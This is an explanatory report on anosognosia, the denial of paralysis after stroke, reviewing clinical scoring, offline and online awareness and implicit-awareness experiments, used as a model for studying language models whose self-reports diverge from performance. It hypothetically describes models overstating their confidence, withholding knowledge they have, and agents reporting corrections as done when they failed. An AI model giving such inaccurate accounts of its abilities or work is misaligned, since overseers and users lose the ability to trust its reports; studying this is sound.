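# Denial in words, knowledge in action: anosognosia as a model for the gap between AI systems' self-reports and their performance

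## What is anosognosia, and what do offline and online awareness mean?

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own deficit, caused by brain damage or disease. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 from the Greek for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". He used it to describe patients who seemed unaware of their hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a stroke in the right hemisphere can paralyse the left arm and leg.

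Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, give a typical bedside conversation. A doctor asks a patient with complete left-sided paralysis whether he can move his left arm, and he says he can. The doctor asks him to reach for the doctor's hand with that arm, then asks whether he has done it. "Yes, I have," he answers, though the arm has not moved. They also quote a letter in which Seneca describes a woman who had gone blind and kept asking to leave because, she claimed, the house was dark.

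Gainotti (2026) points out in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* that a patient with several disabilities may deny one and describe the others accurately. General confusion therefore cannot fully explain the unawareness. Some patients who deny a paralysis still avoid or adapt the actions it would disrupt. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also describe their own abilities, and these descriptions often don't match what the models can do. The clinical work suggests a way to investigate whether a model that misdescribes its abilities lacks the right information or has it and does not report it.

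Anosognosia for hemiplegia usually follows damage to the right hemisphere, but part of that pattern comes from how clinicians test for it. Left-hemisphere strokes often impair language, and patients who cannot follow an interview are excluded. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) describes a comparison of two methods in 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. A spoken interview excluded 22 of them and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest, while a picture-based questionnaire excluded only 12 and found it in 40%. Even allowing for this bias, anosognosia is probably more common after right-hemisphere damage. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors sometimes inject a barbiturate that disables one hemisphere for a few minutes. In most of the studies that Simioni and colleagues review, patients were more often unaware of the resulting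 weakness when the drug went to the right side.

The condition tends to fade quickly. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed patients with right-hemisphere strokes and found it in 32% at about three days, 18% at about one week and 5% at six months. Only 19 patients returned at six months, so the last figure represents one person. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* covers 29 patients who had the condition soon after a stroke and reports that it resolved within a week in 68%.

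### How clinicians score denial

Estimates of the proportion of hemiplegic patients who have anosognosia range from 15% to 54.1%, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025). Much of the variation comes from the choice of test and cut-off.

The most common test is a short interview that the Italian neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. It scores patients by how much prompting they need before they acknowledge their paralysis. A patient who mentions it in reply to a general question about complaints scores 0, and one who mentions it only when asked about the strength of the limb scores 1. A patient who acknowledges it only after the examiner demonstrates it, for instance by asking for a movement the patient cannot make, scores 2, and one who never acknowledges it scores 3.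 Researchers often count only scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia, as in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*. Vocat and colleagues' figure of 32% at three days uses this stricter rule, and including patients who scored 1 would raise it to 50%. Many of those patients may know that an arm is weak but be more concerned about something else, such as pain.

Beccherle and colleagues describe another weakness of interviews. A patient who is asked the same questions repeatedly may learn the answers the staff expect and pass the test without becoming any more aware. General questions are also easy to answer correctly after weeks of hearing about the paralysis in rehabilitation.

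Della Sala and colleagues (2009), in *Vata-m*, tried to address several of these problems with a questionnaire, the Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M). It shows the patient drawings of twelve actions that need both hands or both feet, such as opening a bottle or climbing stairs. The patient rates the difficulty of each from 0 (no problem) to 3 (great difficulty, or impossible), in words or by pointing at a scale. A caregiver rates the patient on the same actions. The score is the caregiver's total minus the patient's, so it ranges from −36 to +36, and a positive score means that the patient overestimates what he can do.

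Two honest observers will also disagree a little, and the lowest cut-off allows for that. For 36 patients the researchers had ratings from two caregivers, whose totals differed by 1.9 points on average with a standard deviation of 2.2. Two standard deviations above that average gives 6.3, and a larger gap between caregiver and patient counts as anosognosia. Scores up to 12 are mild, scores from 12.1 to 24 moderate and scores from 24.1 to 36 severe. The boundaries at 12 and 24 correspond to an average error of one and two points per question. (Beccherle and colleagues list lower cut-offs of 3.8, 8 and 16, which belong to the eight arm questions alone.)

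Four other questions serve as checks and do not count towards the score. Nearly everyone should report, for example, little difficulty drinking from a glass and great difficulty jumping over a lorry. Without such checks, a patient who misunderstood the task and pointed to "no problem" for every picture would look severely anosognosic. Della Sala and colleagues excluded one caregiver and five of their 68 patients for answering these questions wrongly.

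A patient's VATA-M score can never exceed the caregiver's total, so someone who is wholly unaware of a slight weakness still scores as a mild case. The caregiver's rating, which the method treats as the truth, is also one person's judgement of another. Caregivers tended to report less difficulty for patients whose limbs a physiotherapist had measured as stronger, but the correlation was −0.47, so strength accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest must arise because daily life takes more than strength.

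### Awareness away from a task and awareness during it

A patient filling in the VATA-M rates, without attempting them, how well he can do things such as opening a bottle or climbing stairs. His view might change if he tried one.

In 1989 the psychologist Bruce Crosson and colleagues, who worked on rehabilitation after head injury, proposed three levels of awareness that allow for this. Intellectual awareness is knowing in general terms that one has a deficit. Emergent awareness is recognising a problem while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing that the deficit will cause trouble. Beccherle and colleagues apply the scheme to hemiplegia. A patient with only intellectual awareness can say that he has had a stroke and that strokes cause weakness, yet he still insists that he can move, even after failing to. A patient with emergent awareness admits the difficulty in words, but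 only once he tries to act. A fully aware patient knows about the difficulty without having to try. Some patients do seem to change their minds after trying to act. In Vocat and colleagues' study, three days after the stroke, 69% overrated their ability before they attempted an action that involved the weak arm, and 54% still did so just afterwards.

Crosson's levels form a hierarchy. Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy misses much of what clinicians see, because awareness shifts with the task, the setting and the person's beliefs. They emphasized the difference between knowledge a person has before a task and awareness that the task itself triggers. *Online awareness is associated with superior performance on assessments of functional cognition* (2024) explains how researchers now use the terms "offline" and "online". Offline awareness is general knowledge of one's own abilities,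 which a questionnaire or an interview can measure at any time. Online awareness arises while a person is facing a specific task, doing it or just finishing it, and is best measured during the task or immediately after. Intellectual awareness is a form of offline awareness. *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, which compares 31 people with brain injuries and 31 healthy people, groups emergent and anticipatory awareness together as online.

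The 2024 work also gives an example of an online measure. Its 274 participants, aged 55 to 93 and living independently, entered 17 appointments into a weekly calendar while following a set of rules. Afterwards they estimated how many they had entered correctly, and the researchers compared the estimate with the calendar. The median participant overestimated by four appointments. These were not patients with anosognosia. Ordinary people also overrate themselves on hard tasks, which is a reason for caution before attributing anosognosia to an AI system.

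The words "offline" and "online" can be confusing because they have other meanings. Some researchers on anosognosia call a judgement offline when patients make it while watching a video of themselves. This distinction is real, since *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* mentions two patients who recovered awareness of their paralysis after they saw themselves on video. But a judgement about a particular filmed attempt is very different from the general self-knowledge that Toglia and Kirk call offline. Pia and Berti use "on line" for the false claims of movement that some patients make during an attempt. In computing, "online" usually means connected to a network. In machine learning, it often means learning from data as they arrive, while "offline" means learning from a stored collection. From here on, this report uses both words only in Toglia and Kirk's sense.

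### What a language model's self-report is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training has adjusted. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the context changes from one moment to the next. The context is all the text the model can draw on while it produces its next piece, including the prompt (the question or instructions that someone gives the model), any earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can open files, run code or send messages. The result of each step goes into the context and shapes the next one.

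A model generates its self-reports the same way it generates any other text. Suppose a user asks a model whether it can translate Basque, and it answers that it can. The answer may draw on something in the weights that tracks how well the model handles Basque, but it may equally draw on what people have written about chatbots, or on a tendency to sound helpful learned in training. The user can't tell which from the answer alone.

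Toglia and Kirk's division can be applied fairly easily to measurements of AI models. Asking a model in an empty conversation how good it is at finding bugs is an offline measure. Showing it a particular faulty program and asking how likely it is to fix the bug, or asking after the attempt whether the fix works, is an online measure. "Awareness" is the clinicians' word, and using it here implies nothing about whether a model has experiences.

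### Overconfidence and discrimination

Researchers can ask a model for a yes-or-no answer and for its stated confidence, which is the probability of success it gives in words before, during or after a task. For example, a hypothetical coding assistant might state its confidence before each of six tasks and then attempt them all.

| Task | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable throughout a file | 95% | Success |
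| Speed up a slow database query | 90% | Failure |
| Write a function that sorts dates | 85% | Success |
| Repair a faulty login page | 80% | Failure |
| Move a program to a new library | 78% | Failure |
| Find a rare crash in a large program | 72% | Failure |

The six statements average 83.3%, which corresponds to five successes in six tasks. The assistant succeeded at two, or 33.3%. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the success rate, here 50 percentage points.

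The stated confidences are still useful, though, because they mostly rank successes above failures. This property is called discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two successes and four failures make eight pairs. The variable-renaming task, at 95%, had higher confidence than all four failures. The date-sorting task, at 85%, had higher confidence than three of them but lower confidence than the database query. Seven of the eight pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

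Subtracting 50 points from every statement would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would be the same. A second assistant that said "33%" every time would also have no overconfidence, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and its numbers wouldn't help a user decide which tasks to hand over. The first assistant's original numbers would badly mislead a user deciding whether to rely on it at all, because that decision requires the overall level of confidence to be right. Six tasks are too few to establish either the overconfidence or the AUROC of a real system.

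A VATA-M score resembles the overconfidence figure, except that it uses the caregiver's opinion instead of the success rate. Another clinical test, the errand choice test described by Beccherle and colleagues, is closer to a ranking test. Patients see two everyday actions, one that needs a single hand and one that needs both, and choose the one they would find easier in their present state. Of 73 brain-damaged patients, 31% gave distorted answers, and some did well on one of the two tests and badly on the other.

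### Wrong reports and unreported knowledge

A patient says she can lift her left arm, but the arm stays on the blanket. This mismatch shows that her claim is wrong, but it gives no reason to think that her brain has the correct information, because a patient whose brain had received no information about the paralysis would say the same thing. Likewise, the 50 points of overconfidence in the table show that the assistant overestimates its chances, but they give no reason to think that it has more accurate information that it doesn't report. Its good ranking shows that it has some information about its chances, but the ranking is part of what it reports, so it isn't evidence of unreported information.

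Comparing a system's report with its own choices and adjustments can show something more. Vocat and colleagues note that a patient who denies his hemiplegia may still behave sensibly, for example by staying in bed, and that other patients admit the paralysis but act as if it did not exist. If the man stays in bed because he cannot walk, something in him takes account of the paralysis he denies. But he might also be tired, or a nurse may have told him not to get up. Similarly, a model might report a 90% chance of success on a certain kind of task, yet hand off such tasks to another program whenever it has the choice. It may have a better estimate than the one it reports, or it may be following an instruction in its prompt to save time. The case for unreported knowledge is stronger if the behaviour closely matches the deficit, for example, if the patient avoids two-handed jobs but takes on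 one-handed ones that are just as tiring, or if the model hands off the tasks it would have failed but keeps equally long ones that it can do.

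## Do patients who deny a paralysis act as if they know of it?

Some do, but the best evidence comes from a handful of people. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients*, asked patients at a rehabilitation unit near Verona how they would pick up a large object, then had them pick it up. Recruiting twelve patients took three years. Each had a completely paralysed arm and did not acknowledge it in a short interview. Their strokes had happened an average of 75 days earlier (range 22 to 177). Most patients who deny a paralysis at first have stopped by then, so these were persistent cases. The comparison group was twelve patients with hemiplegia who had never shown anosognosia.

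### Where the good hand takes hold

The patients had to lift five objects and hold them level: a saucepan (24 cm long), a basin (31 cm), a tea tray with six glasses on it (46 cm), an umbrella (96 cm) and a wooden rod (130 cm). A person with two working hands takes such an object by both ends, but someone with only one has to take it near the middle, or it tips.

The examiner first showed the patient the object and asked how many hands he would use. If he answered "two", the examiner demonstrated the lift with both hands, and then the patient tried it. Each patient lifted each object four times. The researchers recorded the position of the good hand's thumb as a percentage of the object's length, measured from the right-hand end, so 50% was the middle.

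All twelve anosognosic patients said they would use both hands. Seven then took hold nearer the right-hand end, as if the left hand were about to take the other end. The remaining five took hold closer to the middle, on average more than 25% of the way along. The researchers used 25% as the cut-off for implicit awareness, which is behaviour that takes account of a deficit the person denies in words.

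Earlier work had compared answers to a questionnaire with performance on separate tasks. Such tests can disagree just because one is harder or because they draw on different skills. Here, the patient's statement and action concerned the same tray and came moments apart. The demonstration also made the result less likely, because a patient who only copied the examiner would have reached for the end.

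The table gives each patient's average grip position by object length, calculated from the published figures. The last column is from a second task, described below.

| Patient | Rod and umbrella | Tray, basin and saucepan | All five objects | Spoken awareness when acting (0–15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG | 38% | 42% | 40% | 4 |
| TD | 28% | 29% | 29% | 3 |
| DG | 40% | 20% | 28% | 3 |
| CF | 40% | 18% | 27% | 4 |
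| CB | 26% | 25% | 25% | 4 |
| GH | 49% | 0% | 20% | 4 |
| MD | 38% | 4% | 18% | 7 |
| SA | 34% | 4% | 16% | 1 |
| SG | 17% | 6% | 10% | 8 |
| PS | 23% | 0% | 9% | 6 |
| NC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| AG | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 |

CB is a borderline case. His average was 25.2%, he passed 25% on only two of the five objects, and his difference from the patients below the cut-off was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). The test also made a significant difference easier to find, because it compared each of the five patients with a group the researchers had selected for low scores.

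The results for the long objects are even harder to interpret. GH, MD and SA gripped the rod and the umbrella about as near the middle as the five did, but gripped the shorter objects at or close to the end. Moro and colleagues suggest that a long object may draw a patient's attention leftwards, so a central grip need not reflect any knowledge of the paralysis. Leverage could also produce a central grip. If the rod's weight is evenly spread, holding it level by its end turns the wrist downwards about four and a half times as hard as holding the saucepan does, and the patient may move the hand inwards just because the rod is tipping.

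On the three shorter objects, where both of these explanations are weaker, the two groups do not overlap. The five patients averaged between 18% and 42%, and the other seven between 0% and 6%. CB belongs with the five on this measure. This split was made after the fact, so it isn't a fresh test, but it makes it less likely that the cut-off created the result. The distances are small, though. A quarter of the saucepan's length is 6 cm, less than the width of a hand.

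Neglect is another possible explanation, because it could make a patient look less aware than he is. Many people with right-hemisphere damage fail to attend to the left side of space, and a patient who overlooks the left half of a tray might take it by the right end for that reason alone. To reduce this risk, the researchers placed the objects on the right for patients with neglect. They also gave the task to five patients from the comparison group who had neglect but knew they were paralysed. All five said they would use one hand and took hold near the middle, at 43% to 50%.

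Those five had fairly mild neglect. On a test that asks patients to cross out 40 lines, they found between 25 and 40, while three of the anosognosic patients found only 6, 6 and 14. Among the anosognosic patients, however, neglect did not predict who adjusted. CF and NC each found just 6 lines, yet CF shifted his grip and NC never did. AG found 38 and still took every object by its end.

Habit is harder to rule out. Patients in rehabilitation spend weeks doing things with one hand, and a central grip might become automatic in someone who has no idea why he uses it. The five who shifted had their strokes an average of 97 days before the test, against 58 days for the other seven, as one would expect if practice mattered. But TD shifted after 43 days, and SG did not after 147. The task also counts somewhat against habit, since few people practise holding an umbrella horizontally. Even if the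 grip was a habit, it would have developed because of the paralysis. The patient's movements would have adapted to the deficit, but that would not imply that he held any belief about it, even a hidden one.

Patients may also have corrected their grip during the lift. Moro and colleagues report one average hand position for each object, so a patient who reached straight for the middle of the tray looks the same as one who took the end, felt the tray tip and slid his hand along. Only the first patient would have prepared for the paralysis, since the second would have been reacting to the falling tray.

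The adjustment was also partial. Except for FG, the five took hold about halfway between the end and the place that aware patients chose. One of them, TD, was hardly denying his paralysis by the ordinary standard. In a longer interview, he scored 4 on a scale from 0 (fully aware) to 23. He acknowledged that his arm and leg were paralysed and was mistaken only about what this meant for everyday activities such as dressing. A strict reader could exclude TD because of his interview and CB because of his borderline score, which would leave three clear cases. FG, the clearest of them, was also the only patient in the group with left-hemisphere damage.

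### Changing one's mind on trying

The second task measured emergent awareness. Moro and colleagues asked the same twelve patients to tie a knot, close a moka coffee pot, clap, deal cards and cut a piece of paper. The patients judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. For each action, they scored 3 if they recognised the problem as soon as the examiner asked for the action, 2 if they recognised it during the attempt, 1 if they recognised it only after failing, and 0 if they never recognised it. The maximum total was 15.

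Three patients counted as having emergent awareness: AG with 14 points, NC with 9 and SG with 8. The researchers set the cut-off at the top quarter of the group's own scores, which would pick out about three people from almost any group of twelve, so the count doesn't show how common emergent awareness is. MD missed the cut-off by a quarter of a point. All twelve patients admitted to a problem with at least one action, even if only afterwards.

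Patients whose hands adjusted more to the paralysis tended to be less ready to admit that an action had failed, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two tasks. NC and AG took every object by its extreme end, as if both hands worked, and they were also the two who most readily changed their minds in words. With only twelve patients, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a single store of knowledge about the paralysis feeds both speech and movement, because one might then expect a positive correlation.

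The brain scans are loosely consistent with that interpretation. Patients who did not adjust their grip tended to have damage in the middle temporal cortex and in the white matter in front of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Those who still denied their paralysis after attempting an action tended to have damage in the insula, a fold of cortex on the side of the brain, and nearby areas. Moro and colleagues caution that these comparisons rest on very few patients and need confirmation.

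Patient PS showed another pattern. He scored 1 out of 23 in the longer interview, which is close to normal. But whenever the examiner showed him an object, he said he would use two hands, and on average he gripped it only 9% of the way along. Moro and colleagues describe him as aware in words and unaware in action. That is true of his interview, but in the lifting task what he said matched what he did, and both were wrong. His offline awareness was sound, but he seems to have lost it when he had a tray in front of him.

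*Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2017) gives firmer evidence that trying changes what patients say. Eight anosognosic patients and eight aware ones, all paralysed on the left, rated their ability to do twenty actions that were impossible for them. They gave ratings from 0 to 10 at four points: in an interview, with the tools in front of them, during the attempt and after it. The anosognosic patients' ratings fell during and after the attempt, while the aware patients' ratings did not change. This study compares each group with itself, so it avoids the problem with the top-quarter rule.

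Half of the actions were dangerous, such as cutting one's nails with scissors or moving a full pan off a gas ring. The other half were safer counterparts, such as sharpening a pencil or lifting a tray of glasses. The unaware patients rated themselves lower on the dangerous actions. They may have said "I can't" simply to avoid these actions, rather than because fear brought out something they know but do not normally admit. The aware patients also rated themselves lower on the dangerous actions, and D'Imperio and colleagues concede that nearly everyone avoids such actions if possible.

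They see a better hint in whole-body actions. Hammering a nail is risky for anybody, whereas standing up is risky mainly for someone who is paralysed. The anosognosic patients rated themselves lower on whole-body actions than on those of the arms and hands, and the aware patients did not. But these patients were all in wheelchairs and practised whole-body movements with a physiotherapist every day, so they had many chances to learn which ones went badly. In any case, these are spoken ratings, so they bear on emergent awareness and can't show a patient acting on knowledge that he denies.

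### Questionnaires, choices and reaction times

*Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment* (Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues, 2010) compared words with actions in a larger group than Moro's. Thirty patients with right-hemisphere damage filled in the VATA-M questionnaire and did a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. The researchers scored how the patients approached each task. Anosognosic patients tended to start as if both hands worked, but the two measures did not always agree, and feedback may affect them differently. The study adds useful support from more patients, but the questionnaire and the tasks are different tests, so they could disagree for reasons unrelated to hidden knowledge, a problem that Moro's design avoids.

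Patients' choices between tasks might also reveal whether they know of their paralysis. In 1995 the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran offered anosognosic patients one-handed and two-handed tasks. They consistently chose the two-handed ones, and he concluded that they had no "tacit knowledge" of their paralysis. This account comes from *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, in which Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala developed the idea in 2018 into the errand choice test, with sixteen pairs of one-handed and two-handed actions.

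Some one-handed actions are easier for everybody, so the scoring gives each pair of actions a weight. Sixty-four healthy people answered twice, first as themselves and then imagining that one arm would not move. Rubbing their nose seemed easier than clapping to 53% of them the first time and 98% the second, so that pair has a weight of 45, the difference between the two percentages. Choosing to put a small pan on the stove rather than a large one is worth only 6, because 92% of healthy people choose it anyway. A patient who always picks the one-handed action scores 405, and one who scores below 318 is classed as unaware.

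Unaware patients averaged 236 on this scale. Healthy people answering as themselves averaged 241, and patients who knew about their paralysis averaged 387. The unaware patients therefore judged the actions much as healthy people did.

Of 71 patients, 18 were classed as unaware on both the VATA-M questionnaire and the choice test, 15 on the questionnaire alone and 4 on the choice test alone. So 15 of the 33 patients (45%) who overrated themselves on the questionnaire still chose sensibly between actions. The cut-offs could explain part of this difference, since the choice test has a strict one and the questionnaire also includes mild cases. They probably don't explain all of it, because only eight of the patients the questionnaire identified were mild cases.

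The evidence from the 15 has two other limits. Some of the patients had also taken part in the 2010 study, so the two results are not independent. Also, patients who point to the easier of two pictures are still making a judgement about themselves, and they do not have to act on it. The task is less direct than asking "can you clap?", and it may get a better answer for that reason.

In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) measured patients' reaction times, which patients have little chance to control, when words connected with the disabilities of hemiplegia appeared. Patients who knew about their paralysis responded faster to these words, while anosognosic patients responded more slowly. Nardone and colleagues take this as a sign of repression, in which the patient has some knowledge of the deficit but keeps it out of mind because it is painful. According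 to Moro and colleagues, a 2010 experiment by Aikaterini Fotopoulou's group also found signs of implicit awareness, using a task in which patients had to hold back a response to material about their deficit.

A slow response to a word shows that its meaning has affected the patient, but not that he connects it with his own arm. Nardone and colleagues trace the effect to associations that patients had formed recently, and anyone might form some after weeks on a ward where people talk about paralysis all day. But aware patients hear the same talk, so that can't easily explain why the effect went in opposite directions in the two groups. The result suggests that information about disability reaches some part of the minds of patients who deny their paralysis, though it is weak evidence about what they would do with that information.

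### When the hand agrees with the denial

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a drawing task. If a healthy person draws lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals, because the plan for one hand interferes with the other. *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues, 2012) used this effect to test whether anosognosic patients plan movements for the paralysed hand. The participants were three anosognosic patients, five patients who knew they were paralysed, ten healthy people, and two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand normally but hardly use it.

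All of them wore blindfolds. They drew vertical lines on a tablet with the right hand for 12 seconds at a time, and the tablet measured how far the lines strayed from the vertical. In one condition they used only the right hand. In another they had to draw circles with the left hand at the same time, and in a third they only had to imagine drawing the circles.

When the left hand was supposed to draw circles, the lines that the anosognosic patients drew with the right hand became oval, although the left hand lay still. The effect was about as large as in healthy people moving both hands, and it was statistically significant in each of the three patients. The lines stayed straight in the aware patients and in the two with motor neglect. Imagining the circles did not produce a significant effect in any group. Beccherle and colleagues' review wrongly describes the paralysed hand's circles as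 merely imagined, when the patients were supposed to draw them. All three anosognosic patients believed that they had drawn the circles, and rated the left hand's performance as good or very good.

These patients acted in line with their denial. They said they could move the paralyzed hand, and they planned the movement, which disturbed the movement of the other hand. They also approached everyday two-handed tasks without using one-handed methods.

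This doesn't directly contradict Moro's result. The drawing task told patients to move both hands and left them no sensible way to adapt, whereas someone lifting a tray can always slide his hand along it. A patient might plan a movement for the paralysed hand and still grip the tray in a way that allows for that hand's failure. Garbarini and colleagues proposed testing whether the distortion disappears in patients who show implicit awareness. That would be the experiment to do, since all three of their patients lacked such awareness.

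The next year, Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues looked directly for one-handed strategies in a smaller study, *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*. It included two anosognosic patients and two who knew of their hemiplegia. Six of the sixteen actions in the test could be done with one hand. For these, the two aware patients used a one-handed method every time. They put a bottle between their legs to open it, for example, or slid the good hand under the middle of a tray. The two anosognosic patients never did this. They took one handle of the tray as if the paralysed hand were holding the other, and clapped with one hand in the air.

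### Avoiding a task or adjusting to it

Almost all of this evidence concerns how patients do a task when asked. A patient who denies his paralysis but stays in bed is showing reluctance, which means avoiding, declining or delaying a task, or asking for help with it. Reluctance and adjusted action could have different causes. Tiredness or a nurse's orders might keep him in bed, but neither would explain why he places his thumb nearer the middle of a saucepan. The distinction will also matter for language models, which can turn down a task or do it differently.

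The review *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (2025) mentions patients who deny hemiplegia yet avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Moro and colleagues describe patients who claim that they can walk but seek help when they try. D'Imperio and colleagues add that implicitly aware patients won't try to stand up alone and will ask for help when they need it, which makes rehabilitation easier. These are clinical descriptions, without counts of how many patients behave this way or how often, and without comparisons to equally tired or cautious patients who aren't paralysed.

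None of the experiments above gave patients a real opportunity to refuse and then counted the refusals. Cocchini and colleagues (2018) cite D'Imperio's study as evidence that patients refrain from dangerous activities, but D'Imperio's team asked patients to attempt the dangerous actions under supervision and recorded how well the patients thought they could do them. Cocchini and colleagues also cite Garbarini's 2013 study as evidence of successful one-handed strategies, but only the aware patients in that study used them. Ramachandran came closest to testing reluctance when he offered patients a choice between tasks, and they chose the tasks they could not do.

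The clinical evidence for adjusted action comes from measurements, while the evidence for reluctance is mostly anecdotal. One larger study supports measuring behaviour separately from what patients say. Beccherle and colleagues describe the Motor Unawareness Assessment, a 40-item test given to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. In a statistical analysis of the scores, the items on implicit awareness, which rate patients' behaviour during specific actions, grouped separately from the items on what patients said. A patient's answers are therefore an imperfect guide to his behaviour. But items can also group together because they use the same method, and the analysis doesn't show how many patients deny a paralysis yet act as if they know of it.

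Moro's twelve patients remain the best source for that number. Five of twelve is 42%, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Adding the five anosognosic patients from Garbarini's two studies, none of whom used a one-handed strategy, gives five of 17, or 29%, if nobody took part in both. Most of these patients therefore acted in line with their denial. Anosognosic patients are themselves a minority. In a 2004 study of stroke patients by Anthony Marcel and colleagues, which *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* summarises, 12 of 42 patients with right-hemisphere damage (29%) had anosognosia for their paralysis.

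## Why would words and actions come apart, and what does each explanation predict for AI?

Researchers have explained anosognosia in at least five ways, and only some of these imply that a patient who denies his paralysis has any knowledge of it. He may be mistaken because his brain never detects that his arm has failed to move, or part of his brain may register the failure without changing what he says. Each explanation suggests a prediction about language models, but these predictions extrapolate from research on stroke patients, and a model could fit one of them for reasons unrelated to brains.

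### A plan taken for a movement

When a healthy person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the arm. According to a widely used theory of motor control, the brain also copies the command, and a process called a forward model uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel and look like. A comparator then checks this prediction against signals from the body and eyes. If they differ, the comparator produces an error signal, which can correct the movement and make the person aware that something went wrong.

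Jenkinson and Fotopoulou argue in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* that awareness of a movement depends mainly on the brain's prediction of it. Healthy people often don't notice small differences between what they meant to do and what their hand did, as long as they reach their goal. Anosognosia may be an extreme version of this. The patient intends to raise his left arm, the forward model predicts how a raised arm will feel, no error signal arrives, and he feels that he has raised it.

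Researchers disagree about which part fails. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, so the comparator has no prediction to check and detects no mismatch when the arm stays still. Chris Frith and colleagues argued in 2000 that the intention and the prediction are intact but the signals from the arm are missing, because of brain damage or because the patient neglects that side. Anna Berti and colleagues proposed that the comparator itself is faulty.

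Heilman's version does not easily explain why patients say they have moved, because without an intention there is nothing to mistake for a movement. His group found some support for it in one patient in 1994. Certain chest muscles on both sides of the body normally contract when a person uses either hand, but this patient's stayed still when he tried to squeeze with his weak hand. However, he could squeeze a little, so he was not completely paralysed, and Berti's group doubted that he had anosognosia for hemiplegia at all. They recorded activity in a muscle at the back of the neck when the examiner asked a patient with clear anosognosia to reach with the paralysed arm. In the drawing experiment by Garbarini and colleagues, a plan for the paralysed hand distorted the lines drawn by the good one, which also suggests that the intention survives.

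*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the intention to move produces the false experience of moving. Four anosognosic patients and four aware ones were given a lifelike rubber hand, which they took for their own left hand. In some trials patients had to move the hand themselves, and in others they expected an experimenter to move it. In the key trials of both kinds, the rubber hand stayed still, and the experimenters asked whether the left hand had moved. Anosognosic patients were more likely to say that it had when they had intended to move it themselves. When they expected someone else to move it, they could see that it had not moved. The hand was in the same place both times, so neglect of the left side can't explain the difference. The experiment shows that intention can override sight, but four patients in each group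 are too few to show how common this is.

A faulty comparator explains why a patient misjudges an attempt to move, but it less easily explains why he still believes his arm works between attempts, even after falling when he tries to get out of bed. Some patients also recognise that a leg is paralysed but not that an arm is, which would require a separate comparator for each. Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues (2022), in *The 'healthy side' of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, add that the theory cannot account for implicit awareness. Without an error signal, it is hard to see what would lead a patient to take a tray nearer the middle with his good hand.

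A language model's plan is what it has written about what it will do, and the result is the text it produces or the changes its tools make. If something like a comparator failure occurs, the model's reports of success will match its plan even when the result does not. Suppose an agent writes that it will correct three faults in a program, and a researcher makes one of the corrections fail without an error message. A report based on the plan will list three corrections, even if the agent has since reopened the file and the uncorrected line is in its context. If the agent never sees the file again, missing information is enough to explain its mistake, and the agent is more like a patient in Frith's version, who gets no signals from his arm.

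The rubber-hand experiment suggests a control. If another program was supposed to make the correction and failed, the same agent should notice, because it has no plan of its own to mistake for the result.

### Failures that leave the belief unchanged

Many anosognosic patients notice when an attempt fails but still think they can perform the action. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, asked 11 anosognosic patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed action, such as putting on gloves. The patients had up to a minute to try it. They then rated the attempt and immediately rated again how well they would be able to do it. They did this twice, with one object 30 cm to the left of their midline and a different one 30 cm to the right.

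Most patients rated their attempt lower than they had forecast, and neglect did not seem to stop them from noticing failures on the left. Most new forecasts stayed close to the low rating on the right but rose again on the left. One patient insisted that putting on gloves was possible in general and had just not worked this time: "If we were at home, this would be no problem."

Kirsch and colleagues describe the process with a formula from Bayesian statistics, a method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

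new forecast = old forecast + *w* × (rating of the attempt − old forecast)

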